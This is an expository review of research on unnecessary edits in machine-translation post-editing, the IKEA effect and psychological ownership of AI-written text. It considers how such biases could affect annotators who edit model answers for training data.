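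Even a majority vote among judges can give a doubtful answer about whether an edit was necessary. *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?* (Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which three evaluators labelled each sentence as correct or not by majority vote. One sentence they labelled correct, from a course description, says the course will discuss technical solutions "to reduce the use of solvents and their recycling". This could be read to mean that the solutions will reduce recycling. One trainee changed it to "to enable their recycling", which removes the ambiguity. The edit was unnecessary according to the evaluators' label, but it might well help a chemistry student reading the description.

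A stricter judge counts less over-editing and more under-editing in the same work. Suppose a translator changes 30 words out of 100. A lenient judge sees 15 faults in the machine's text, all among the changed words, and so counts 15 unnecessary edits and no missed faults. A strict judge sees 35 faults, 25 of them among the changed words, and so counts 5 unnecessary edits and 10 missed faults. The Finnish results show more unnecessary edits, and the Greek results more missed faults. The Finnish students may really have edited more and missed fewer faults, but stricter judging in Greece, where a single annotator assessed the edits, would produce the same pattern.

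Newer schemes are meant to separate edits that were merely unnecessary from those that were unnecessary but welcome. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) labels each change to wording that had nothing wrong with it as value-adding, unnecessary or error-introducing. Deleting a redundant Finnish pronoun might well count as value-adding. But the annotators still see which wording is the edit, so an annotator who thinks well of editing could be generous with that label. None of these studies had readers compare the two wordings without knowing which came first, so they count preferential edits, and we don't know how many of those are cosmetic.

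### Does experience make a difference?

Stasimioti and Sosoni found that experienced translators made nearly twice as many unnecessary edits per word as novices, and concluded that experienced translators tend to overcorrect. But the experienced translators also made more edits that were both correct and necessary, and they corrected about 64% of the faulty words, compared with 42% for the novices. Unnecessary edits made up about the same share of all edits in both groups (28% and 29%).

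The difference per word is also statistically fragile. The reported *p*-value is 0.03, but the test appears to treat each translator's two texts as independent observations, and a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold. De Almeida found no clear correlation between post-editing performance and experience in either translation or post-editing. People's opinion of machine translation seemed to predict performance better.

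Individual editors vary far more than these group averages do. On the same BBC page, the 33 Finnish students took between 5 minutes 37 seconds and 39 minutes, and used between 113 and 3,347 keystrokes to insert or delete text. A developer who finds many needless edits in a dataset should therefore check whether a few people made most of them before concluding anything about annotators in general.

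### Does it matter who the editor thinks wrote the text?

People who expect machines to make mistakes might "correct" a sentence they think a machine wrote but leave the same sentence alone if they think a person wrote it. Scansani and colleagues tested this with 47 students on a master's course in Bologna. All of them received the same English translation of two university course descriptions, produced by a neural system. The researchers had edited it so that it could pass as human work and half of its 60 sentences were correct. They told 23 students that the text was machine output and 24 that a human translator had written it. They asked the students for publishable quality but encouraged them to use the existing text as much as possible and not to over-edit.

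Whether students believed they were editing a machine's translation or a person's made no significant difference to how much they changed. In sentences that the evaluators judged to need no changes, the estimated HTER was 9.0, or nine changes per hundred words, for the supposed machine translation and 7.3 for the supposed human one. In incorrect sentences, it was 23.6 and 25.4, respectively.

An experiment of this size could miss a small effect. All of the students also said beforehand that machine translation is useful to translators. People who distrust it might respond more strongly to the label, since de Almeida found that opinions of the technology seem to matter.

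In *Does the perceived source of a translation ... impact student revision quality?*, Li and Daems (2025) gave sixteen Chinese students two short English translations each, one of a news text and one of a literary essay. One translation was by a person and the other by a neural system, and the human and machine versions of each text contained the same number of errors. The students guessed the source of each translation and then revised it. They were given guidelines to keep as much of the text as possible. Two professional translators classified the changes.

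Students most often made unnecessary changes to error-free passages in the human translation of the news text, and least often in the human translation of the essay. Half of the students who read the human news translation took it for machine output, while everyone who read the human essay translation recognised it as human. This pattern does not establish that suspecting a machine led to the extra edits. The machine's news translation, which seven of eight students correctly identified, received fewer unnecessary changes than the human one. The students also judged for themselves whether a translation came from a machine, so someone who found a passage clumsy could have both guessed "machine" and rewritten it because of the clumsiness alone.

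Li and Daems also report that students revised better when they believed that a person had translated the news text and a machine had translated the essay. Some of these comparisons rest on very few people, since only one student mistook the machine's news translation for a person's. The quality score also doesn't count unnecessary changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym. It is the number of errors a student corrected minus the number they introduced, divided by the total number of errors, with serious errors counting double.

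In 2020, Daems and Macken misled professional translators about whether a human or a machine had translated a text. According to Li and Daems, the professionals changed machine translations most when they believed they were revising a human colleague's work, and those revisions also improved the texts most. If translators over-edited because they expected a machine to make mistakes, they should have changed the machine translations more when they knew a machine had produced them.

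### Highlights and suggested corrections

Software can highlight the particular words it rates as doubtful, which gives an editor a more specific reason for suspicion than a label on the whole text. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such highlights with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them did the main editing of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, half working into Italian and half into Dutch.

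In each language, three translators worked without highlights. Three others saw highlights from a model trained on human error annotations, three saw highlights wherever the translation system itself had been uncertain, and three saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The last set was a best case, since professionals had already agreed that something should change in those places.

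The Italian translators edited 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while the Dutch translators edited 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. The researchers suggest that cultural factors may play a part. Personal habits could also explain some of the difference, since only three people per language worked without highlights. The researchers found that whether a translator left a passage unedited depended strongly on the individual.

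To test whether the highlights caused edits or only marked places that translators would have changed anyway, the researchers compared each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had not seen any. In Italian, these translators were still 2.8 to 6 times as likely to change the words in the highlighted places as the rest of the text. The highlights had therefore marked words that were likely to be edited anyway, and seeing them made translators edit those words more often. In Dutch, highlighted text was 2.5 to 4.3 times as likely to change as the rest when translators could see the highlights, and 1.8 to 2.6 times as likely when they could not. The Dutch translators made no more edits overall with highlights than without, but they concentrated their edits on the highlighted words.

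Sarti and colleagues did not sort the edits into necessary and unnecessary, so the additional Italian edits may have been improvements, and some evidently were. Italian texts edited with the best-case highlights ended up with fewer errors, and in both languages translators who saw highlights corrected more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted. Yet most translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing. Annotators' explanations of their own changes may therefore be unreliable, because people may not notice what prompted them.

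van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, went a step further and offered translators replacement wording. Eight professionals edited eight English–Dutch texts, two in each of four conditions. They worked without help, with highlights from an error-detection model, with highlights where another model would have changed the text, or with those same highlights plus the model's proposed wording, which they could insert with a click.

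The professional translators changed about half of the highlighted passages and accepted 49% of the suggestions. The acceptance rate ranged from 27% to 77% between translators, and was 60% for biomedical texts and 37% for news. Many of the rejected suggestions were not wrong. Some were preferential edits that the translators saw no need to make, though they might have made similar edits themselves elsewhere.

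Translators fixed 62.5% of the planted errors without help and 84% to 91% with highlights or suggestions. That gain overstates what the software could do alone, because the researchers added highlights by hand wherever the models had missed a planted error. The final quality ratings were about the same in every condition. The researchers also observed that mistaken highlights annoyed translators, but that translators saw them as a matter of preference when a suggestion was attached. An annotation tool that proposes rewordings could similarly make a needless change look like a reasonable option.

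### Were the translators trying to look busy?

None of these researchers varied the pay or told some editors that nobody would check their work, so they did not test signalling directly. There are also several problems with inferring signalling from a high rate of unnecessary edits by editors who were told to edit lightly, on the grounds that they knew nobody wanted those changes.

Instructions for light post-editing make more edits count as unnecessary. Deleting a redundant pronoun is ordinary good editing in a text meant for publication, but it breaks the rules of light post-editing. A count of 40% in a light post-editing task therefore includes changes that most readers would welcome as well as changes that no reader would care about.

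The Finnish students did the task in courses taught by the researchers, so they may well have wanted to look diligent. But the instructions asked for few edits, and a teacher who knew this would think better of a student who followed them. A wish to look diligent would explain the unnecessary edits only if the students believed that their teachers would reward visible effort anyway.

These editors also had other ways to prove they had done their job. Every text contained real faults, so fixing a few would have shown that they had read it. In the Bologna experiment, half of the sentences were faulty and the researchers collected the data anonymously, yet students still changed correct sentences. A small detail from Finland also suggests that students weren't changing words just to show that they had worked. All three systems translated "how" as *miten*, but only one of the 33 students replaced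 it with the synonym *kuinka*, which would have taken almost no effort.

Shared taste explains more of the evidence. Nearly everyone who edited the rule-based text removed pronouns, and Koponen and colleagues suggest that changes almost all editors make may improve readability. The changes to "you" are harder to interpret. Some students changed the plural to the singular and others did the reverse, because they wanted a consistent text and either form would do. Without that reason, edits in both directions would normally suggest that the editors had no real preference. The direction of edits is therefore a better test for signalling in isolated sentences, or in texts whose wording is already consistent.

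Vague instructions cannot fully explain unnecessary edits, because translators made them even when the guidelines told them to avoid stylistic changes. Still, clear rules can be hard to apply. Koponen and Salmi describe a 2014 study by Flanagan and Christensen in which three trainees understood the guidelines on grammar and meaning but interpreted those on style differently. The trainees said they had spent a lot of time on unnecessary stylistic changes. None of these studies gave different instructions to different editors of the same text, which would be necessary to measure how much the instructions matter.

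The evidence is mixed on whether people edit because they expect a fault. Telling trainees that a machine wrote the text had no clear effect, but every second sentence was faulty, so trainees in both groups had equal reason to be suspicious. Highlights create a much more specific expectation, and they increased editing in Italian but not in Dutch. Professional habit may also explain unnecessary edits, although experienced and novice translators made similar shares of them, which suggests that years of work do little to strengthen the habit.

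### What can older counts say about better translations?

The neural system in the Finnish experiments dates from 2016 and translated "your Twitter username" as something like "dressed in Twitter". Current models seldom make mistakes like that. Better translations leave fewer necessary edits, which changes the counts even if editors keep the same habits.

Suppose that a fraction *e* of the words in a text are faulty. An editor corrects a fraction *c* of the faulty words and needlessly changes a fraction *u* of the acceptable ones. The unnecessary share of the edits is then

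$$\frac{u(1-e)}{u(1-e) + c\,e}$$

If an editor corrects 80% of faulty words and changes 5% of acceptable ones, a 1,000-word text with 200 faulty words will receive 160 necessary edits and 40 unnecessary ones, so 20% of the edits are unnecessary. If a better system leaves only 20 faulty words, the same editor, working at the same rates, will make 16 necessary edits and 49 unnecessary ones, and the unnecessary share will rise to 75%.

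A developer therefore shouldn't assume that 34% or 40% of the edits to a modern model's answers are unnecessary. The proportion of acceptable words that people change is a better guide, but it also varies. It ranges from 8% to 35% in the recalculated results and was highest for the stilted rule-based text. Editors may find less to object to in more natural output. If the editor in the example changed only 1% of the acceptable words in the better translation, about 10 of the 26 edits, or 38%, would be unnecessary.

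Girletti (2024), in *Working with Pre-translated Texts*, analysed real assignments in which in-house linguists at Swiss companies revised human and machine translations. The linguists edited the human translations less often, and their changes were smaller in scope. They concentrated on mistranslations in the machine translations, while in the human ones they mainly supplied synonyms or rephrased sentences. The share of optional edits was slightly higher for human translations, as expected when a text has fewer errors to correct, but most edits to both kinds of text still counted as necessary. A 75% share of optional edits is therefore not inevitable, at least among professionals doing their normal jobs.

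Li and Daems describe a similar pattern in a 2022 study by Macken and colleagues, who followed a literary text through post-editing and then revision. The post-editor mostly corrected the machine's errors, while the reviser mostly made preferential changes, such as stylistic ones. The same could happen when several annotators revise a chatbot's answer in turn, because the later ones may find little left to correct.

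Scourneau and De Faria Pires tested the effect of more natural output directly. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, translate a British newspaper editorial about the future of the European Union into French twice. They asked only for a translation in the first prompt, while in the second they also asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure and warned against copying English constructions. Twelve master's students, six working from each version, then had 110 minutes to bring the translation up to full quality.

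The students who started from the more idiomatic version seemed to make fewer edits, but they also left more errors and made fewer successful corrections. This is only an early indication, since the study used a single text and six students per version. If it holds up, better-sounding text would discourage both needless and necessary edits. A low number of edits would then be weak evidence that editors had become more disciplined or that the text they left alone was correct.

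## Why do people value things more after working on them?

A translator who replaces an acceptable phrase may sincerely think the new one is better, perhaps partly because they worked on it. That would be an example of the IKEA effect. Psychologists have also studied effort justification, a related tendency to value an outcome more because it was hard to obtain. Most of the experiments use discussion groups, toys and storage boxes instead of texts, which has the advantage that researchers can often compare what someone made with an identical object that someone else made.

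### Embarrassment and a dull discussion

*The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) describes an experiment with 63 college women who had agreed to join discussions on the psychology of sex. A third of the women first had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading twelve obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Another third read five milder words, such as "virgin" and "petting", and the rest read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new group, but everyone heard the same recording about animal behaviour, which the researchers had made as dull as they could.

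The women rated the discussion and its participants on 17 scales, for a maximum total of 255. Those who had read the obscene material gave an average total of 195, compared with 171 after the mild test and 167 after no test. The women were assigned to these groups at random, so the difference can't be explained by some having been keener to join from the start, as it might be among people who put up with a harsh initiation outside the laboratory.

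Aronson and Mills explained the result with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash and try to reduce that discomfort. A woman who has embarrassed herself to join a boring group can tell herself that the test wasn't so bad or that the group is better than it seems. A worse test is harder to play down, so she raises her opinion of the group instead. The mild test made almost no difference, and Aronson and Mills concluded that an initiation must be unpleasant enough to be "a genuine investment". A light edit might not meet that condition.

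Money can also weaken the need for justification. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) recounts another 1959 experiment, in which Festinger and Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell others that a tedious task was interesting. Those who got $1 were more likely to rate the task as enjoyable afterwards, because $20 was enough to justify the lie. In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, Kamau (2013) repeated the initiation experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of severity also depended on whether they received a reward for completing it. By this reasoning, a well-paid annotator has little need to justify an edit by overrating the result.

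The theory has less support from real initiations. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001), in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*, compared new members of two Dutch student organisations. One put its recruits through a week of hard labour, little sleep and long roll-calls at a campsite, followed by evenings of public humiliation. The other's initiation was much gentler. The harsher initiation did not make the group more attractive, but the organisations also differed in size, politics and whether they admitted men, and these differences could have hidden a real effect.

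### Boxes, origami and Lego

*The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) named the effect and reported four experiments on it. In one, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected a ready-made one. Each student then bid on the box in front of them. The researchers would draw a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much would buy the box at that price. Because a student's bid didn't affect the price, it made sense to bid exactly what the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average, and non-builders bid 48 cents. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.8 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for non-builders.

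In an origami experiment involving 106 people, some participants folded a frog or a crane and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Other people, who did not know the makers or their bids, offered only 5 cents for the same figures. A third group offered 27 cents for frogs and cranes folded by experts, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued the experts' work.

The makers also seemed to think that others would value their cranes as highly as they did. The researchers asked 14 more students to fold cranes, bid on them and guess what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed 21. If editors behave the same way, asking them whether other readers would prefer the new version won't correct the bias, because they will sincerely say yes.

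Norton and colleagues then tested whether the work has to end in success. They put 118 students in pairs and gave them small Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received a finished model, some built one, and some built one and took it apart. Each student bid on both their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder would get the set.

| What the student did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set | Difference |
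|---|---|---|---|
| Received a finished model | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built a model | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built a model and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the students who had built a model and left it standing bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's.

In the last experiment, 39 people assembled storage boxes, but the researchers told some of them to stop before the final two steps. Those who finished bid $1.46 and those who stopped early bid 59 cents. The difference was about the same whether or not people considered themselves do-it-yourself types.

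Norton and colleagues conclude that labour raises value only when it succeeds. The unfinished boxes are weaker evidence for this than the Lego. Nobody in the box experiment received a ready-made box, so the bids can't show whether partial work raised the value a little or not at all. A finished box is also a better object than an unfinished one, though the remaining steps were easy and the buyer would have had all the parts.

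### Ownership, past investment and taste

People also value things more merely because they own them. In one form of this, which economists call the endowment effect, owners ask a higher price to part with a thing than non-owners would pay for it. Białek, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Owning leads to valuing*, combined 26 samples totaling 3,024 people and found an average effect of 0.57 standard deviations.

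Researchers can separate making from owning by giving people something they did not make, or by letting them make something they cannot keep. The ready-made Lego sets are an example of the first, and being assigned one added only 6 cents to a student's bid. In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood tried the second approach with 64 children aged five and six, who built foam monsters after hearing that the toys would stay on the museum wall. The children valued toys by dividing ten gold coins between them. Over the experiment, the number of coins they gave their own monster rose by 0.92, while the number they gave an identical one fell by 0.06. Their preference for their own monster was no weaker than that of children who could take theirs home.

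However, Marsh and colleagues also found that owning an object can produce a similar preference, even in children who did not make it. In another experiment, some children built a monster and then had to exchange it for a different one, which they could keep as a reward. These children came to value the monster they received above an identical one, and the gap was not reliably smaller than for children who kept the monster they had built. Making an object and owning it each seem to be enough to raise its value, at least for children.

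The sunk-cost fallacy is different because it concerns whether to continue. People who commit it keep putting money or effort into something because they have already put so much in. If past effort were enough to raise the value of the result, the students who built and dismantled their Lego should have bid at least as much as those who only built it, since they did more work, but they bid about half as much. Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012), in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, suggest that the IKEA effect may contribute to sunk-cost mistakes, as when managers persist with a failing project because they overrate it.

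A maker may also like the result because it suits them better. IKEA boxes and Lego kits rule out this explanation, since the builder follows instructions and ends up with a standard product. Editing a text rarely separates taste from labour, because the editor chooses the words. An editor who types in a change that somebody else has dictated would be closer to the IKEA case. The same problem affects *Neural correlates of overvaluation and the effort to save possessions*, in which people decorated pretzels and then rated their own as nicer than other people's. They also worked harder to save the pretzels they rated as nicer, regardless of who had decorated them, so taste mattered too.

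Marsh and colleagues also checked whether handling an object or paying attention to it was enough to make children value it more. Five- and six-year-olds who built a monster preferred it to an identical one, but those who used a monster as a counter in a board game or carefully drew its decorations did not. Three- and four-year-olds showed no reliable preference for what they had built.

### How large is the effect?

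Other researchers have found the IKEA effect with different objects and people. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the original result in adults. In *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, British and Indian children raised their valuation of a monster they had built by 1.06 and lowered their valuation of an identical one by 0.27. The difference between the two monsters explained about 19% of the variation not explained by other factors. This difference was much the same whether children built alone or with someone else, which is relevant to editing because an edited answer is also joint work.

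Researchers recruited 30 students for *Visualizing the IKEA effect*, a brain-imaging study, and excluded four because they did not value the things they had assembled more highly. Results from the remaining students can help show what happens in the brain when the effect occurs, but they are not independent support for the effect and cannot show how often it occurs.

Pelled's meta-analysis gives the best overall estimate. Across 45 studies, working on a product raised how much people valued it by an average of 0.57 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.69). If valuations follow a bell curve, someone who worked on a product will value it more than someone who did not about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The average effect on liking was also 0.57, across 17 studies.

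The published literature probably exaggerates the effect. When small studies with weak results go unpublished, the remaining small studies show larger effects than the big ones, and two statistical tests showed signs of this bias. Trim-and-fill, a method that estimates which studies are missing and recalculates the average as if they were included, lowered the effect to 0.38 (interval 0.25 to 0.51), or about 61% instead of 66%. Results also varied widely between studies, so neither average reliably predicts the effect for a new kind of task.

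Pelled found no significant difference overall between physical products (0.63) and products that people created on a computer (0.53), or between products that people customised (0.58) and those they did not (0.56), but the combination of product type and customisation did matter.

| | Physical product | Digital product |
|---|---|---|
| Not customised | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Customised | 0.44 | 0.63 |

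An edited text is a digital product that the editor has customised, so the relevant average would be 0.63. But if the edit is so slight that the editor hardly feels they chose anything, the better comparison may be the average of 0.29, which is not clearly different from zero. These averages come from separate studies of playlists, T-shirts, software and other goods, so something besides customisation may explain the differences.

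The meta-analysis's closest evidence on very small contributions comes from seven studies of 3D-printed objects, such as key chains and egg cups. Pelled treats these as involving the least effort, because people only pressed a button to start the printer. The average effect was 0.34, compared with 0.61 in the other studies, but seven studies are too few to establish that this difference is real or that pressing the button had any effect. Marsh and colleagues varied the amount of work directly by having some children attach ten pieces to a monster and others only the last five. The children who did half the work valued the result just as highly.

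### Three disputed explanations

According to dissonance theory, people value things more because of the effort they put into them. *Work More, Then Feel More* offers some evidence that effort distorts how people judge what they produce. People who worked under more effortful conditions thought their results were better, but independent judges saw no difference. If effort itself created the value, though, more effort should create more of it, and the results with half-finished monsters and dismantled Lego are evidence against that. Marsh and colleagues concede that their task was fun, so the children may not have felt that ten pieces took more effort than five. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* found no consistent evidence that exerting physical force made people value items more, though the researchers caution that their design may have hidden an effect.

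The effect may also depend on who benefits from the work. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that effort raised the value of rewards people earned for themselves, but not of rewards they earned for someone else. This may matter for annotators, who improve texts for a developer and its users and keep only the pay.

Mochon and colleagues argue instead that people value what they make because it shows they are competent. They had some people build a Lego car and others inspect a finished one. Builders bid $1.20 for the car and non-builders bid 57 cents. Builders also felt prouder of the car and more eager to show it off. Those feelings statistically accounted for the higher bids, but good mood did not. However, the researchers asked about pride only after the bidding, so people who bid high may have reported more pride to match their bids.

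Another experiment varied people's need to feel competent. Before building or inspecting a storage box, participants wrote an essay about the personal value they ranked highest or the one they ranked ninth. Writing about an important value is supposed to satisfy the need for a positive view of oneself. Among those who wrote about the unimportant value, builders bid 72 cents and non-builders 46. Among those who wrote about the important one, builders no longer bid more than non-builders (49 cents against 58). This is the most direct evidence for the competence explanation, though the difference between the two essay groups only just reached statistical significance.

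The remaining explanation is that people treat what they make as part of themselves. Marsh and colleagues favour this view, partly because the effect appears at about the age when children are developing a sense of self. They also cite a study in which people who saw themselves as independent showed a stronger effect than people who defined themselves through relationships. But the later comparison of British and Indian children found no such cultural difference.

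Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whatever its legal status. Across 13 studies, Pelled found that the IKEA effect was larger when working on the product increased this feeling more. Pelled suggests that effort may merely trigger a sense of ownership, which would make the IKEA effect a form of the endowment effect. A child can know that a toy must stay on the wall and still think of it as "mine", so the result from the children whose monsters stayed at the museum doesn't settle this question.

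### Changing three words

Suppose an annotator receives a finished 200-word answer, changes three words and compares the new version with the old one. Dissonance theory predicts almost no bias toward the new version, because the change took only a few seconds and the pay justifies that small effort. The competence explanation predicts a bias if the change felt like an achievement. Correcting a false statement about boiling points might give an annotator some pride, but swapping "needs more" for "requires additional" probably would not.

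If the bias comes from ownership, it depends on whether changing three words makes a text feel like the editor's own. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper, lists three sources of that feeling: controlling a thing, knowing it well and putting something of oneself into it. Editing can provide all three when the editor's decisions "meaningfully shape the work", which most cosmetic edits don't seem to do. Researchers have since asked people whether AI-written text feels like theirs.

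To affect an annotator's choice, the bias also has to favour the edited version over the original, and some of it may apply to both. Students who built a Lego model bid 42 cents for their partner's set, while those who received a finished model bid 26. An annotator who has edited an answer might similarly come to like both versions more, which would not affect the choice between them.

The largest uncertainty is how the completion condition applies to editing. The students who dismantled their Lego and the people who stopped two steps early had all done what the researchers asked, so finishing the assigned task was evidently not enough to make them value the object more. They also needed to end up with a finished object. Every submitted edit leaves a finished answer, so on this reading even a synonym swap could make an annotator favour the new version.

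The builders turned loose parts into a box, but the annotator started with a complete answer, so changing three words may have completed nothing. Norton and colleagues never had people alter an object that was already finished, so their experiments can't show whether the effect requires people to complete the thing themselves. If it does, the effect should depend on what the annotator thought of the original answer. Someone who thought it was fine and changed a word for show should not grow fonder of the result. But an annotator who wrongly believed it was faulty would feel they had finished the job, and could sincerely prefer a version that independent readers find no better. Annotators should be less attached to the new version if they fix one sentence but know that others are still wrong, or if a reviewer later reverses their change.

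## Does editing AI-written text make people feel it is theirs?

An annotator who changes three words of a model's answer might feel that the answer is now partly theirs, like it more, or misjudge how good it is. Only misjudging it can corrupt a label in training data. Suppose independent readers would give both the original and the edited version 6 out of 10. If the annotator feels proud of the edited version but still gives both a 6, the scores are accurate. If editing makes them fonder of both versions and they give each a 7, the comparison is still a tie. But if they give the original a 6 and the edited version a 7, the developer records a preference that readers don't share.

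The developer may never ask for these ratings on an edited pair, because the edited version automatically ranks first. But the annotator's opinion still affects whether they submit a change or undo it. Someone who overrates their own wording will submit changes that a more detached editor would drop.

### How much does a person have to write?

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) came close to testing a light edit in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. Each of their 30 participants wrote one postcard from New York alone, edited an AI-written one by changing up to 30 words, chose one of three AI-written ones, and was given another AI-written one. The participants then rated who each text should belong to, on a scale from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI").

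People felt far more ownership of the postcard they had written than of the other three, and they did not feel reliably more ownership of the one they had edited than of the one they had simply received. Editing made them feel more in control of the content, and people who felt more in control tended to feel more ownership. With 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of editing. Still, editing 30 words changes a large share of a postcard of 100 to 200 words, and much more than editing three words changes in a 200-word answer.

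Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, varied how much people wrote before the model did. Participants produced stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns, either by writing alone or by giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a prompt of a required length. Joshi and Vogel measured ownership as the average of four ratings from 1 to 7 for personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection.

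| What the participant wrote | Ownership, first experiment (31 people) | Ownership, second experiment (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | – |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Ownership rose with the length of the prompt until the prompt was about as long as the story, then stopped rising. Even people who wrote more words than the model felt less ownership than people who wrote the story themselves. Effort can't explain this difference, because participants in the first experiment found the longest prompts about as demanding as writing alone but felt 1.7 points less ownership. Ownership correlated more strongly with how closely the finished story resembled what participants had typed (0.75) than with the time they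 had spent (0.45).

An annotator works in the opposite order, starting from the model's text and making the final changes. If ownership depends on resemblance, a three-word edit should produce very little of it, since nearly all of the finished answer is the model's. The kind of text may also matter. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Wasi and colleagues found people felt more ownership of AI-assisted emails than of AI-assisted poems. Results from short stories may therefore understate how much ownership annotators feel over practical answers.

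### Owning less and valuing more

How much ownership people feel is also a poor guide to what they think of a text, or to how good it is. In *Support Or Substitution*, an experiment with 136 people, access to ChatGPT improved performance on a problem-solving task but reduced ownership of the result. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of personal goals that a language model had written, although those goals scored higher on a standard checklist for well-formed goals. Joshi and Vogel describe a study in which poets felt less ownership when they used a tool that suggested metaphors, especially when the suggestions were "particularly good". They also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people gave up some of their pay to get AI help, even though having the AI as the main writer lowered their ownership.

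Two experiments have tested for the IKEA effect in work made with AI. In *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024), 174 people in Germany created images with a generative model. They valued the images more when creating them had required more human effort.

Nemeth and Czuprak (2025), in *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration*, ran a randomized trial with text that people produced using ChatGPT. Those who took part in making the text considered it better and would have paid more for it. Nemeth and Czuprak say this refutes earlier studies that found no IKEA effect in text generation, and they credit their result to including all the background factors known to trigger the effect jointly.

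If that explanation is right, the earlier null results may apply better to annotation, because an annotator who corrects one answer after another for pay is unlikely to meet every condition a researcher would set up to produce the effect. The trial also doesn't show that anyone misjudged the text, since participants rated it by their own preferences.

The participants who had worked with ChatGPT were also more satisfied with it and would have paid more for it. They therefore felt some goodwill toward the tool itself, and annotators could likewise feel some toward the model's original answer.

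Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found something similar with forecasts. In one study, 288 people estimated how 20 high school students had ranked on a standardized mathematics test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's estimates, but the researchers told them these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to accept all of the model's estimates or none, some could move each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and some could overrule 10 of the 20.

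People were much more willing to use the model when they could modify its estimates, and they made better forecasts as a result. In another study, the size of the permitted change made little difference to whether people chose to use the model. People who could adjust the estimates were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

Accuracy improved because people relied on the model more. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but that small adjustments can do only limited damage. An annotator who is allowed to change a few words could likewise become happier with the model's answer without improving it. Together with the postcard results, this suggests that a small edit can make people feel in control without making them feel that the text is theirs.

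### Making a draft sound like oneself

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people editing AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apologies. People usually want these texts to sound like them, so they have a reason to edit a generic draft. Each participant picked six of eight writing tasks and wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, they supplied some details, an OpenAI model drafted about 150 words, and they edited the draft to reflect their own style. They had to spend at least two minutes on each draft but could change as little as they liked.

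The researchers, at the University of Maryland, measured style with LUAR, a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its training pulls together texts by the same author and pushes apart texts by different authors, even when the subject varies. They chose it because it was the best of the style models they tried at telling which participant had written which unassisted text. To compare two texts with lists *a* and *b*, they calculated the cosine similarity:

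$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) makes the score depend only on the pattern of the numbers, not their overall size. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with nothing in common score 0.

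Suppose style consisted only of contractions and dashes. A participant's own writing has four contractions and one dash per paragraph, and the model's has one contraction and four dashes, which gives a similarity of 0.47. If the participant adds a contraction to the model's paragraph, its similarity to their own writing rises to 0.65, but its similarity to the model's writing is still 0.98. LUAR's numbers don't correspond to such simple features, but the arithmetic is the same, so an edit can bring a text closer to a person's style and still leave it much closer to the model's.

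In the experiment, editing made the drafts more similar to the participants' unassisted writing by 0.55 standard deviations and less similar to the model's writing by 0.41. Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, also rated the edited versions as less likely to be AI-written. But the edited texts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own. Each one was also more similar to other participants' edited texts than to its own editor's unassisted writing.

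Participants also rated how well each text captured their style. They rated the edited texts 0.56 standard deviations higher than the unedited drafts, and no lower than the texts they had written alone. Within each person's texts, the ratings correlated only weakly with the LUAR scores (0.24). After the experiment, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit a model's draft than write alone when personal style mattered.

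The measured gap may be larger than the real one. The two unassisted texts came from different writing tasks, and a person might reasonably write an apology differently from wedding vows. The model's texts also resemble one another more than different people's texts do, which makes it easier for a text to come close to the model's style. Baumler and colleagues add that LUAR may pick up features that participants don't consider part of their style. Alternatively, participants may have looked for well-known signs of AI writing, such as dashes, and missed subtler ones.

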